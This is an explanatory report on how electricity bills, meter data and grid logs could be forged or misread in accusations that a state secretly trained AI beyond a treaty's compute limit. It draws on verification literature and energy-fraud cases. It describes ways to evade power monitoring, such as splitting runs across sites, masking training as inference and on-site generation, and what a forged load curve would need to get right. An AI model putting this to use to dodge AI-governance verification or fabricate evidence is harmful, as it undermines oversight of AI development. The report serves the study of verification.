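# Forged electricity records and grid evidence in accusations of secret AI training

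## Why would electricity records be used to accuse a state of secret AI training?

Training a large AI system uses a great deal of electricity because many thousands of specialized chips must run for weeks or months. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would forbid states from training systems with more than a set amount of computation. A state that broke such an agreement would probably leave traces in its electricity records, such as bills, meter readings and grid operators' logs. A rival could obtain these records and present them as evidence, or forge them. There is no publicly known case of a state forging electricity records for this purpose, so anyone studying how such a forgery might be exposed has to reason from related fields, such as the study of grid disturbances, audio forensics, energy market fraud and the history of intelligence.

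Suppose states A and B have both signed an agreement of this kind, and state A brings a file to a neutral panel. The file contains a year of hourly readings from one substation in state B, twelve monthly bills to an obscure company, and an extract from the regional grid operator's log. According to the readings, the site drew almost nothing until spring, then several hundred megawatts day and night for about three months, then almost nothing again. State A says a source inside the utility supplied the file, and argues that only a prohibited training run would explain this pattern. State B replies that the site never used that power and that the file is fake. State B loses nothing by denying the accusation, whether or not the denial is true. The panel cannot enter the site, and state A will not let it meet the source.

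The bills, readings and log are the disputed record. The panel lacks an independent signal, meaning a measurement of the same events that was outside the control of whoever made the record.

### From megawatts to computation

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A site that draws 10 megawatts (MW) for a full day uses 240 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy. Engineers call the power that a site or region draws at a given moment its load. A substation log lists loads, while a bill mostly reports the total energy used in a month. That total doesn't show how the load varied. For example, 7,200 MWh in thirty days could be a steady 10 MW, or 20 MW for twelve hours a day.

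The agreements would set their limits in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations performed by a computer. Proposals that name a hard ceiling on training put it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Electricity use serves as a proxy for that count. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reason that an outsider who can measure the energy reaching a data center with reasonable accuracy should be able to convert it into an approximate number of operations. The total is the integral over time of P(t) × e(t), where P is the power going into the chips and e is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy.

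P is the easiest value to determine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works through the same conversion and warns that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with sensors attached to it. A chip may do useful work at less than 1% of its theoretical speed or at around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. The same power reading could therefore correspond to different numbers of operations, depending on whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one for its users (inference). e also changes with each generation of hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in chip performance per watt, so a megawatt-hour would power roughly two and a half times as many operations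 after two years.

Electricity records would be used mainly because most other ingredients of AI are harder to monitor from outside. Baker and colleagues compare six ingredients by how specialized each is to large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is. Training data and algorithms occupy almost no space. Chips do best on both measures, while electricity has a large footprint but is only somewhat specialized, since everybody uses it. They also note that large AI data centers often have their own substation or a power plant next door. This matters for state A's file because the log of a data center's own substation is close to a record of one customer's electricity use.

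### How far the proposals trust energy monitoring

Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring as one of the "national technical means" of arms control, the methods a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects. They describe a passive form, in which spies obtain grid data, and an active form, in which someone places devices to measure the grid. State A's file comes from the passive form. They expect coarse measurements to catch only large violations and rely on other methods to cover the gaps. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. Those economists had to assume that the energy figures were sound, which a panel assessing state A's file cannot do.

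Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) would draw about 130 MW, enough that surveillance of power grids and off-grid generation might find them. But 5,000 H100s would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to be useful for detection. Because methods for training one model across many distant sites keep improving, they worry that a violator would split a large run across twenty sites of that size. They would rather have inspectors track the chips themselves from the factory onward.

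*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, five of which include some monitoring of power consumption. Analysts would search utility records for a high load that hardly changes between day and night. A utility would notice such a load at 10 MW, but many other sites have similar ones. The paper cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, with single sites reaching 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. The paper concludes that the size of a load cannot by itself identify a site as AI. A state could also hide a data center's consumption by generating power on site, since that power never passes through the utility's meter.

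Their other reservation is that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation. In a dispute between hostile states, the utility is in the accused state and answers to its government. The accuser must either go without the data or get it through theft or an insider, and if it gets the data it will have good reasons to hide how. That secrecy would protect a forger as well as an honest source. Baker and colleagues come close to this point when they note that one drawback of using national intelligence to verify agreements is that third parties find its results harder to verify.

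Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think a state can use unilateral methods to learn the broad outline of another's activities, including its investments in power infrastructure. These methods are of limited use for learning what the computers actually did, so for that the researchers look to measures in which the inspected state takes part.

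Baker and colleagues would use electricity meters in a setting quite unlike the hypothetical. The meters would be on the power supply of servers in declared data centers, with tamper-evident packaging and video cameras to reveal interference. Even then, they consider power draw too coarse to determine which kind of AI work a site is doing. Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator could disguise training as inference by accepting, say, a 20% loss of speed. If measurements from a guarded meter leave that much uncertainty, a file of unknown origin should be trusted even less.

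### When the accuser supplies the data

Most of this work is about searching for a hidden data center whose location is unknown, where the fear is of missing it. With a forgery, the accuser names the site at the start, so the task is to examine the record. Some of the weaknesses above then matter less. For example, a 6 MW site is hard to pick out among ordinary customers, but a forger chooses the load and has no reason to choose one that proves nothing. Only a large load makes a persuasive accusation, however, and a real load that large should have left traces elsewhere on the grid.

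The literature offers little help with accusers who fabricate power data, which neither Wasil and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten discuss. Wasil and colleagues do mention doctored logs, but as something the inspected party might use to deceive inspectors inside its own data center. Baker and colleagues note that an audited organization could forge financial documents to hide what it has done, and their remedy is to make it easier for its staff to speak out. They also recognize that inspectors could act in bad faith, and suggest that states may trust a third party more than a rival to carry out inspections. The abuses by inspectors that they name are stealing information and compromising equipment.

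An accuser could gain a good deal from a successful forgery. Baker and colleagues list, in order of severity, what an inspecting body might do with evidence that is suggestive but inconclusive. It could ask for clarification, then concentrate its inspections on the suspected site, then demand more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows, up to reading the accused state's code. In extreme cases, it could demand that some or all of that state's AI computing clusters shut down during the investigation. Baker and colleagues intend these steps for honest doubts. They do not draw this inference, but their list suggests that a forged file would not have to be completely convincing. If it were merely hard to dismiss, it might still give a rival access to secret software or keep the accused state's chips idle for several weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how states should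 settle such a dispute to separate research on institutions.

### The grid around the meter

The panel has some hope because a customer's meter is connected to the power grid, and people elsewhere measure other parts of the grid.

Power travels long distances at high voltage. Substations contain transformers that lower the voltage for local use and switches that can cut off a line. A big customer may have its own substation. The utility installs a meter where its network meets the customer's, and bills from the readings. Separately, the grid operator monitors the flows through its substations to run the system from minute to minute. One load therefore produces several records, usually held by different people, and a forger has to account for more of them than the one presented as evidence. Utility staff could alter some records at the source, and an outsider could imitate the records' format.

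The substation connects to a synchronous grid, a network of power plants and users whose alternating current runs at one shared frequency. Most of continental Europe belongs to a single synchronous grid, and the mainland United States has three. The nominal frequency is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America, but the actual frequency always varies slightly. Wires store practically no energy, so generation has to match load at every moment. When somebody switches on a large machine, the extra energy comes at first from the spinning mass of the generators, which slow down a little. Because the generators all turn in step, the frequency falls across the whole grid. Control systems then raise the output of some plants to restore the frequency. When load drops suddenly, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. Anyone can record these changes with a suitable instrument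 plugged into a wall socket, even hundreds of kilometers from the cause.

Operators divide the work of keeping this balance. Each is responsible for a balancing area, a region in which it must match generation and exchange with neighboring areas to the load. The area control error (ACE) measures the mismatch in megawatts. To calculate it, the operator compares the power crossing the area's borders with the scheduled amount, then corrects for the help the area must give the whole grid when the frequency departs from its nominal value. If an area scheduled 500 MW of imports but is importing 800 MW while the frequency is nominal, it is 300 MW short. An operator that expects a new load can schedule generation to cover it, so a real load doesn't necessarily cause a large ACE. The load must still appear in the area's accounts as additional generation, additional imports or less consumption by others.

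Power plants at the far end of the grid burn fuel or pass water through turbines to supply all of this. The three possible sources of independent evidence are frequency, regional balance and fuel. Their value depends on who took the measurements, since state B's own grid operator is hardly neutral and state A may have had access to the operator's computers.

### Genuine, real, and training

The panel has three questions to answer, and the answers can differ, but State A has offered its file as proof of a single fact.

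- Is the record genuine? That is, did the utility or operator whose name is on it produce it at the stated time, and has it stayed unaltered since?
- Was the load real? Did that site draw that much power during those hours?
- Was the load AI training, of the kind and size that the agreement prohibits?

A utility can issue an authentic bill for electricity that nobody used if a meter is faulty or someone has fed false readings into the billing system. Examining the bill's paper, file format or digital signature would only confirm that it came from the utility.

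A forged utility log can also describe a real load. An intelligence service may know of the load from a source it cannot reveal, and forge the log to present the information. A panel that exposed the forgery would be wrong to conclude from it that the site had stood idle.

Even a genuine record of a real load may describe a cryptocurrency mine or a data center serving a finished model to its customers. None of the grid measurements can confidently distinguish these from prohibited training, for the reasons given by Koopmanschap and Barten and by Baker and colleagues. Telling them apart requires evidence about the chips and what they ran.

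The accusation stands only if the electrical load was real and was used for training. Whether the electricity records are genuine matters mainly because, until someone produces independent evidence, those records are the panel's only reason to believe the load existed.

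## How much electricity would the alleged run use, and what would its load look like?

Before examining state A's file in detail, the panel can work out the load the alleged run would need from four numbers: the operations in the run, the useful operations a chip performs each second, the length of the run, and the power per chip, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. If the file shows only a tenth of the energy the run would need, it cannot support the accusation, even if it is genuine. The calculation won't identify who made the file.

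### From operations to megawatts

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes limiting training runs to 10^27 FLOP. Suppose a state is accused of reaching that limit in 100 days on H100s, and that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second.

1. Dividing 10^27 by 4×10^14 gives 2.5×10^12 seconds of work for a single chip, or about 28.9 million days.
2. To finish in 100 days, the operator needs about 289,000 chips.
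3. At 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip, which is Scher and Thiergart's 130 MW per 100,000 H100s, the load is 376 MW.
4. Over 2,400 hours, that comes to about 900,000 MWh, or 900 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

The alleged run would be very large. *Frontier training power draw* (Poleg) puts the largest known training run at just over 100 MW as of August 2026. But data centers big enough for the alleged run do exist. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, lists several whose computers alone can draw more than 600 MW.

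Other proposals set much lower limits. Of the four with a hard ceiling that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two choose 10^27 FLOP, one 10^25 and one 10^24. The load falls in proportion:

| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Load | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 289,000 | 376 MW | 900 GWh |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,890 | 3.8 MW | 9 GWh |
| 10^24 FLOP | 289 | 0.4 MW | 0.9 GWh |

The lowest of these ceilings comes from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It is slightly below the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. A run of that size needs no special grid connection. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimated peak loads of 0.41 to 1.49 MW for training projects in Brazil and Mexico, which the ordinary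 supply of most urban industrial parks there could carry. Some regulatory thresholds are lower still. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites one of 10^21 FLOP. A single H100, which draws about as much power as a toaster, would reach that in 29 days.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The useful speed of the chips is the least certain input. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, 100,000 H100s have a peak speed of 99×10^18 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the example assumes that each chip achieves about 40% of its peak. By the firm's account, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.15×10^25 FLOP on some 20,000 older chips in 90 to 100 days, which implies a similar 40 to 44% of peak.

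The draft treaty implies a faster rate of about 10^15 useful FLOP per second per chip, since it says that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. An H100 cannot reach that speed with 16-bit numbers, but its peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, and the treaty's rate is about half of that higher peak. At this rate, a 10^27 FLOP run would need only 112,000 chips and 146 MW.

Estimates of the power per chip vary less. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page multiplies a chip's rated power, 700 watts (W) for an H100, by 1.82 to cover other computing equipment and by 1.14 to cover cooling and losses in the building, which gives 1.45 kW at peak. Chips rarely draw their full rated power for a whole run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses an average of 75% of rated power during training and a building multiplier of 1.1 for the largest companies. Combined with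 Epoch AI's multiplier for other equipment, these figures give about 1.05 kW. Sherwood News lists xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis at 300 MW for 230,000 chips, or 1.3 kW each, which is between the two estimates.

With these ranges for speed and power, a 10^27 run on H100s could draw about 120 to 420 MW for 100 days and use 280 to 1,010 GWh. The panel could therefore reject a file that shows 30 GWh, but it would have no grounds to reject one that shows 700 GWh.

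The length of the run changes the load but not the total energy. The 376 MW example would need half as many chips and draw 188 MW if the run took 200 days, or draw 752 MW if it took 50 days, using about 900 GWh in either case. The total energy in the disputed record is therefore a better test of the alleged FLOP than the peak load.

Newer chips usually lower both figures. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same amount. At Colossus 2, xAI's larger Memphis site, the computers can draw 946 MW and provide 1.112 million H100-equivalents, which works out to 0.85 kW per equivalent. Epoch AI's method gives 1.27 kW for an actual H100 before cooling. If cooling adds the same share, chips like those at Colossus 2 would cut the three loads in the table by a third, to about 250 MW, 2.5 MW and 0.25 MW. The smallest would fit in two or three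 racks of the kind described in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which each hold 72 chips and draw over 100 kW. Newer chips are not always more efficient, however. By the same calculation, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs on the company's own chips, needs 1.27 kW per equivalent, the same as an H100.

The panel would have to know which chips state B allegedly used, and state A has not identified them in its file. If the megawatts state A alleges are too low for a run on H100s, it can reply that state B used newer, more efficient chips.

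### The load over days and over seconds

A training run's load rises when the job starts, stays high day and night, and falls when the job ends, so it looks like a plateau on a chart of daily averages. The load can still be very unsteady from second to second.

Training repeats a short step throughout the run. In each step, every chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, so that they all start the next step with the same model. They have to wait for the slowest chip. A chip draws close to its rated power while it calculates, and can fall close to idle power while it exchanges results.

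In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published power readings from a large job on racks of H100s. Because the chips work in lockstep, their power swings add up instead of canceling out. The swings repeat at intervals from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the job, and most of their energy lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz. A single data center's load can swing by tens of megawatts.

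In *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper bound on the swing in a cluster's power draw. They assumed that every H100 alternates between 700 W and about 100 W, and that the power supply loses a tenth of what it takes from the grid. Each chip then adds 667 W to the swing, for a total of 66.7 MW with 100,000 chips. By the same formula, the 376 MW example could swing by up to 193 MW at every step, the 10^25 run by up to 1.9 MW, and the 10^24 run by up to 0.2 MW. Real swings are smaller because chips do not go fully idle while they exchange results, and steps vary slightly in length.

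Longer interruptions also show up in the load. Operators regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that they don't lose weeks of work if something breaks. Many chips sit idle during the save, so the load dips. Breakdowns are common in clusters of this size, and SemiAnalysis blames networking equipment in particular. When a breakdown stops the job, the load drops at once, then climbs again after the operator restarts from the last checkpoint. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026), the load changes by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when jobs start, save checkpoints or recover. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, has warned that a large site's demand may fall by 300 MW in moments and return just as suddenly (E&E News, *AI power demand creates ‘high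 likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*).

A sudden drop in load does not necessarily come from training, though, because data centers of all kinds switch to backup power when a fault disturbs the grid. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes a line fault on July 22, 2026, after which numerous data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid, reducing load by roughly 3,000 MW.

State A's file would show very little of this because each hourly reading averages thousands of training steps into one number. Following a swing that repeats every second requires more than two readings a second. Bashir and colleagues point out that utilities built their meters to add up consumption over much longer periods, and that substation measurements have traditionally covered minutes to hours.

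The panel should also ask whether each log entry is an average or a momentary reading. Chaudhary and colleagues assume that a typical job spends four-fifths of each step calculating. About one in five momentary readings of such a job would fall in the low-power phase, even at one reading a minute. The swings would therefore show up as scatter in a log of momentary readings but disappear in a log of averages.

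### How operators smooth the swings

Operators have good reason to get rid of the swings, which can damage generators and disturb other customers. A utility may therefore limit how fast a customer's load can change. According to NVIDIA, power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Choukse and colleagues tested three remedies for the swings.

A program called Firefly keeps the chips busy by monitoring each one and giving it pointless calculations whenever its activity drops. It could hold a chip's power use as high as the chip's full rating, and it slowed training by less than 5%, but it also occupied many of the servers' ordinary processors.

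NVIDIA built a similar function into the GB200, a successor to the H100. The operator sets a minimum power, a maximum rate of change, and a delay before the chip may power down. In the team's simulation, applying a minimum of 90% of rated power to the swings recorded from the H100 job raised energy use by 10.5%. The function cannot flatten the load completely, because the minimum can go no higher than 90% and brief peaks still reach 110%, so the load can still vary by a fifth of rated power.

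Batteries or similar devices in the racks can charge while the chips exchange results and discharge while the chips calculate. This wastes far less energy. The devices would have to be very large to cover the start and end of a job as well, so Choukse and colleagues recommend combining them with control of the chips.

A site can also install storage at its grid connection. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulates a battery for the slower changes in load and a supercapacitor, which stores less energy but reacts faster, for the faster ones. In a model of the northeastern United States grid, the pair reduced the resulting frequency disturbance by more than 80% at every monitored generator. Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* that operators will need storage at every level, from the chip to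 the grid connection.

Smoothing may turn the abrupt end of a job into a gradual slope in the record, because the chips hold their minimum power for a while and then step down. It may also make the run use more electricity for the same computation. If the 10.5% increase applied to the whole site, the example's 900 GWh would become nearly 1,000 GWh. The H100 predates the GB200's smoothing controls, so an operator with H100s would have to rely on software like Firefly or on energy storage.

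### Loads that look the same on a bill

A monthly bill for the 376 MW example would show about 270,000 MWh, and several other kinds of customer could use the same amount.

The closest match is a data center that serves finished models to users. Bashir and colleagues describe its load as smooth, rising and falling each day with user demand, whereas a training load doesn't depend on the time of day. Hourly data could show that difference, unless the operator filled the quiet hours with other work or served customers across many time zones. Such a site may also be legal. Aguirre would allow inference at up to 10^20 FLOP per second. If that limit counts useful operations, 250,000 H100s running at the speed in the example could lawfully serve users while drawing 325 MW. If it counts the chips' peak speed, the lawful load is about 130 MW.

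The chips in a cryptocurrency mine work independently, so nothing makes them pause together at every step as chips in a training run do, but only very fast measurements would show the difference. Mines can still drop off the grid suddenly. Cuthrell (2026) reported that NERC issued its highest level of alert in May 2026, addressing both mines and AI training sites. The alert followed occasions when more than 1,000 MW of computing load had vanished within seconds.

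Aluminum smelters and chip factories can draw several hundred megawatts, and in rare cases nearly 2,400. Bashir and colleagues call them slow-moving loads without the second-by-second swings of training. This difference largely disappears if the operator of a training site smooths its load. A smelter is still easy to recognize because it takes in ore products and ships out metal.

Far more sites use as much electricity as a smaller run would. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 MW, and note that large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw about 1 MW around the clock. The bill for a 10^25 or 10^24 run might equally belong to one of these customers, so a forger could take a warehouse's real bill and change little except the name.

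### Why a bill may not match a run

A bill covers one connection to the grid over one period. A training run need not respect either boundary.

Some of the power may be generated on site and never cross the grid connection. Sherwood News reports that Colossus ran 35 portable gas turbines on its own site. If a site uses 376 MW and its own turbines supply 300 MW, the utility bills it for only 76 MW, so a small bill doesn't clear state B. But suppose the grid turns out to have had no room for a 376 MW customer. If state A then claims that on-site turbines supplied the power, it contradicts its own file, in which the power came through the substation, and it needs evidence of the turbines and the fuel they burned.

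The run may also span several sites. Baxtel, a trade site, reports that Meta built a cluster of 129,000 H100s across five adjacent data centers. At 1.3 kW per chip, the cluster would draw 168 MW, or about 34 MW per building if Meta divided the chips equally. If each building had its own meter, no single bill would show the total. If the 376 MW example were split equally among twenty sites in different regions, each site would have a load of about 19 MW.

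The opposite case would be harder on state B. A large site may run several jobs at once, and its electricity bill covers all of them. Ten runs of 10^26 FLOP use as much energy as one run of 10^27, but a treaty that forbids only runs above 10^27 would permit all ten. To prove a violation, state A would have to show that the computation went into a single model, and electricity records don't contain that information.

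### What a forged load curve would have to get right

A forger who invents a load of several hundred megawatts must first make the megawatt-hours consistent with the alleged FLOP, chip type and run length, within the wide margins above. The load must also fit the site's capacity. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so a site that averages 376 MW would usually have a capacity of about 470 to 630 MW. One dedicated run might come closer to the limit, but a log that shows a site drawing exactly its connection's capacity for three months is suspicious.

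The quiet periods are harder to forge correctly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) tested H100 servers on an American research supercomputer. Each H100 drew 696 W under stress and 72.5 W when idle. An idle server, including its CPUs, drew about 12% of its full power. By that ratio, the site in the 376 MW example would still draw roughly 45 MW with every server on but idle. A log that shows the load falling to zero at each checkpoint is therefore inconsistent with how the hardware behaves.

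The near-zero load before and after the plateau in state A's file raises a similar problem. Operators install and test hundreds of thousands of chips in stages, which would normally produce weeks of rising, irregular load before the run. The load would fall so low afterward only if they switched the machines off or removed them. A state that feared discovery might do that, but an ordinary operator would give such expensive equipment more work. The abrupt beginning and end don't prove forgery, but state A should have to explain them.

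The plateau should show some irregularities. Cooling systems work harder in hot weather, so a load that lasts from spring into summer should drift upward a little. In three months, some equipment would almost certainly fail and interrupt the job. If a fault on the regional grid made neighboring data centers switch to backup power, the panel can check whether the log shows a reaction at that minute. Some sites stay on grid power during such faults, so a missing reaction would count only slightly against the file.

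The panel should give no weight to the absence of rapid swings in the load. Hourly readings could not have recorded them, and even a fast instrument might have shown a nearly level load if the operator had smoothed it. The presence of swings would also give state A's case little support, because Choukse and colleagues have published what they look like and a forger can copy them.

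## How could bills, meter data and grid-operator records be falsified?

Even a forger who gets the arithmetic right must put the figures into a record, either by inventing a document or by changing entries in a real database. A forger could also use accurate readings of a real load to mislead. How easily a panel could expose the falsification depends mostly on who holds the other records of the same electricity.

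### The records left by one megawatt-hour

A site that draws 376 MW uses a megawatt-hour about every ten seconds. The utility's meter adds it to the total for the current interval, which may last five minutes or an hour. The utility's computers collect these totals in a database, and once a month the billing system adds them up and applies a price. At an assumed $50 per MWh, the site's monthly bill would be about $13.5 million. Somebody must have paid it, so a bank should have a record of the payment.

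In regions with a wholesale electricity market, the grid operator also uses the meter totals to work out what each buyer and seller owes. Buyers and sellers check this calculation, called the settlement, because an error would cost one of them money.

Control rooms rely instead on telemetry, the power and voltage readings that substation sensors send every few seconds. The operator also publishes its region's total load, usually hourly, but that total doesn't show individual customers.

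| Record | Who could change it | Where else to look | Usual detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | Utility metering staff, or anyone with physical access | The customer's own meter, if it has one | 5 to 60 minutes |
| Utility database | Staff with editing rights, or an intruder | The meter's memory, backups, the company selling the power | Same as the meter |
| Bill | The utility; anyone can imitate a copy | The customer, its bank, its auditors | One month |
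| Market settlement | The grid operator | The traders on each side of the sale | 5 to 60 minutes |
| Control-room telemetry | Operator staff, or an intruder | The control rooms of the utility and neighboring operators | Seconds |
| Published regional total | The grid operator | Anyone who downloaded it earlier | Usually one hour |

A changed entry does not prove fraud. When a meter fails to send a reading, the utility fills the gap with an estimate and corrects it later. Grid operators also often recalculate a settlement weeks or months after the electricity was delivered.

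Honest records of the same event also disagree. Many data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power during a line fault on July 22, 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents readings from PJM Interconnection, the regional grid operator, alongside preliminary ones from Dominion, the local utility. PJM's total load fell by 3,779 MW and Dominion's by 3,869 MW, a difference of 90 MW, but the timing matches less well. PJM's load had already fallen by the full amount at 07:56:45, while Dominion's timeline puts the last 1,099 MW of the loss at 07:57:40. The two stages in that timeline add up to 4,069 MW, which is 200 MW more than Dominion's own overall figure.

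A panel that treated every mismatch as a sign of forgery would throw out genuine records. It should be more suspicious of readings that supposedly came from different instruments but agree to the last digit. Utilities often pass their sensor readings to the grid operator, so two control rooms may hold copies of one measurement. The panel has to trace each reading back to its sensor before counting it as independent.

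### Inventing a document

Fabricating a bill or a log takes the least access. The forger needs a genuine example to imitate and enough knowledge of the site to make the details plausible. The forgery doesn't alter the utility's own records, so they still contradict it.

In an ordinary fraud case, an investigator could ask the utility for its copy and compare it with the disputed record, but here the utility answers to state B, the accused. If the utility's database shows no load at the site, state A can say that state B erased the entries after the accusation. The comparison would prove that one version is false, but not which one. Copies that left the utility before the dispute began, such as a settlement statement held by a trader in another country, are more useful.

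Some official records contain false figures from the start because they report what a company said it would do. The best-known example comes from Enron, the American energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. Its lawyers described several of its traders' methods in a December 2000 memorandum. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, published the memorandum in May 2002.

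The traders called one of these methods "Fat Boy". California's grid operator required companies to submit balanced schedules, with supply equal to expected load. Enron wanted to sell spare power at the real-time price, so it overstated its customers' load. For example, if it expected them to use 500 MW, it could schedule 1,000 MW of both load and supply. The customers would use 500 MW, and the operator would pay Enron for the other 500 MW.

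The meters in this scheme were accurate, and Enron relied on them. It was paid for the surplus only because they showed that its customers had used less power than scheduled. The meter readings for each hour showed that the scheduled load was wrong, but the public did not learn that the errors were deliberate until FERC released the memorandum.

State A's file includes an extract from a grid operator's log. Operators keep schedules as well as measurements, and the panel should find out which the extract contains. A schedule records planned load, so the extract could be genuine even if that electricity was never used.

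### Real data under a false name

A forger can also present accurate data about one thing as evidence of another. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) describes a fraud of this type by a company called Ketchup Caddy.

The victim was the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. MISO pays large electricity users to be ready to cut their use in an emergency, and lets other companies enroll them and collect the payments. Ketchup Caddy's second owner, a programmer, wrote a tool that collected customers' usage data from an Illinois utility's website. The company then enrolled customers found in this data without asking or telling them.

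MISO wanted evidence that each customer could reduce its load, but at the time it accepted a "mock test" on paper instead of a real reduction. Ketchup Caddy searched the usage data for an hour or two when a customer's consumption happened to fall, and submitted graphs of those periods. The readings were genuine, but the dips were ordinary, and the customers had never agreed to reduce anything on request.

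MISO rejected some of the registrations because other companies had already enrolled the same customers, but it approved the rest. Ketchup Caddy sold 211.1 MW of promised reductions for the year that began in June 2019, 303.2 MW for the next year and 372.3 MW for the year after that, almost as much as the load in the 376 MW example. The scheme lasted about 28 months and ended after an anonymous tip to MISO's hotline. FERC ordered penalties of $25 million against the company and $1.5 million against the owner who had devised the scheme. He had admitted in testimony that he knew the customers would not reduce their use if called upon.

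This was probably not the only such scheme. FERC also investigated whether the former head of another company, Voltus, had registered MISO customers without their knowledge between 2016 and 2020. That case ended in a settlement with no admission or denial of the alleged violations.

Ketchup Caddy's fraud lasted so long partly because the company sold a promise. MISO would have discovered it in the first emergency that called on those customers, but an untested promise leaves no trace on the grid, while a real load of 376 MW would leave several. The case better illustrates how a forger might get realistic data, because an outsider obtained real consumption data for many customers without any access to the utility's internal systems. With such data, a forger could copy the load of a real factory or cryptocurrency mine, including its small irregularities, and put another company's name on it.

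Statistical tests would not detect a load copied from another customer, because the readings are real. The panel would need to find that customer. It could also ask for the whole year's data at full detail. Ketchup Caddy's graphs covered selected weeks, and readings that look meaningful in a short extract may look routine next to the rest of the year.

### Staging a real load

Two paper mills in Maine went further and changed how much power they actually took from the grid. They were enrolled in a program that paid customers for using less electricity than usual. ISO New England, the regional grid operator, ran the program and calculated each new customer's usual consumption, or baseline, by averaging its hourly meter readings over five business days.

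The larger mill, at Rumford, used about 95 MW and had its own 110 MW generator, so it normally bought little from the grid during the day. The details come from FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Competitive Energy Services, the consulting firm that proposed the scheme. On the five baseline days in July 2007, the mill turned its generator down by 30 to 40 MW from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and bought the missing power from the grid. Its grid consumption rose from 5–10 MW to 30–45 MW, then fell back every evening. After the five days, the mill went back to running its generator as usual, and the operator's formula counted the difference from the baseline as a reduction.

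Accepted offers also kept the baseline from changing, because the operator excluded those days when it updated the average. The mill offered its "reduction" at the lowest permitted price on almost every working day, and the operator nearly always accepted. The mill spent about $120,000 on extra power for the staged days. By February 2008, the operator had paid out $3.34 million.

The smaller mill, at Lincoln, did the same thing. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against its owner, the mill spent about $10,000 to raise its grid consumption from about 16 to 19 MW during its five days, and the grid operator paid $445,901 over the following months.

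All the meter readings were correct. After the Rumford generator broke down in November 2007, the grid operator, ISO New England, helped to preserve the false baseline by advising the consultants to restore the July figure, because it did not know how the mill had produced that figure. A panel could be misled in the same way if it took an operator's confirmation of a figure as evidence that the figure reflected normal use.

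The scheme ran for about six months. In January 2008 the operator announced that several participants had inflated their baselines, either by consuming more power or by turning down their own generators. It proposed raising the minimum price for offers, and FERC opened an investigation in February. The operator's five-minute readings showed the Rumford load rising shortly before seven and dropping at six, matching the hours of the payment program. The mill's managers and the consultant explained the plan under oath. Before the baseline days, the consultant had emailed the managers an estimate of what the extra power would cost.

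Competitive Energy Services argued that no rule had forbidden any of this, that the mill's purchases varied too much to have a normal level, and that ISO New England could not have been deceived because it had the meter data all along. FERC rejected these arguments, finding that turning the generator down in those hours made no economic sense except to raise the baseline, and that passing off the result as normal consumption was fraud.

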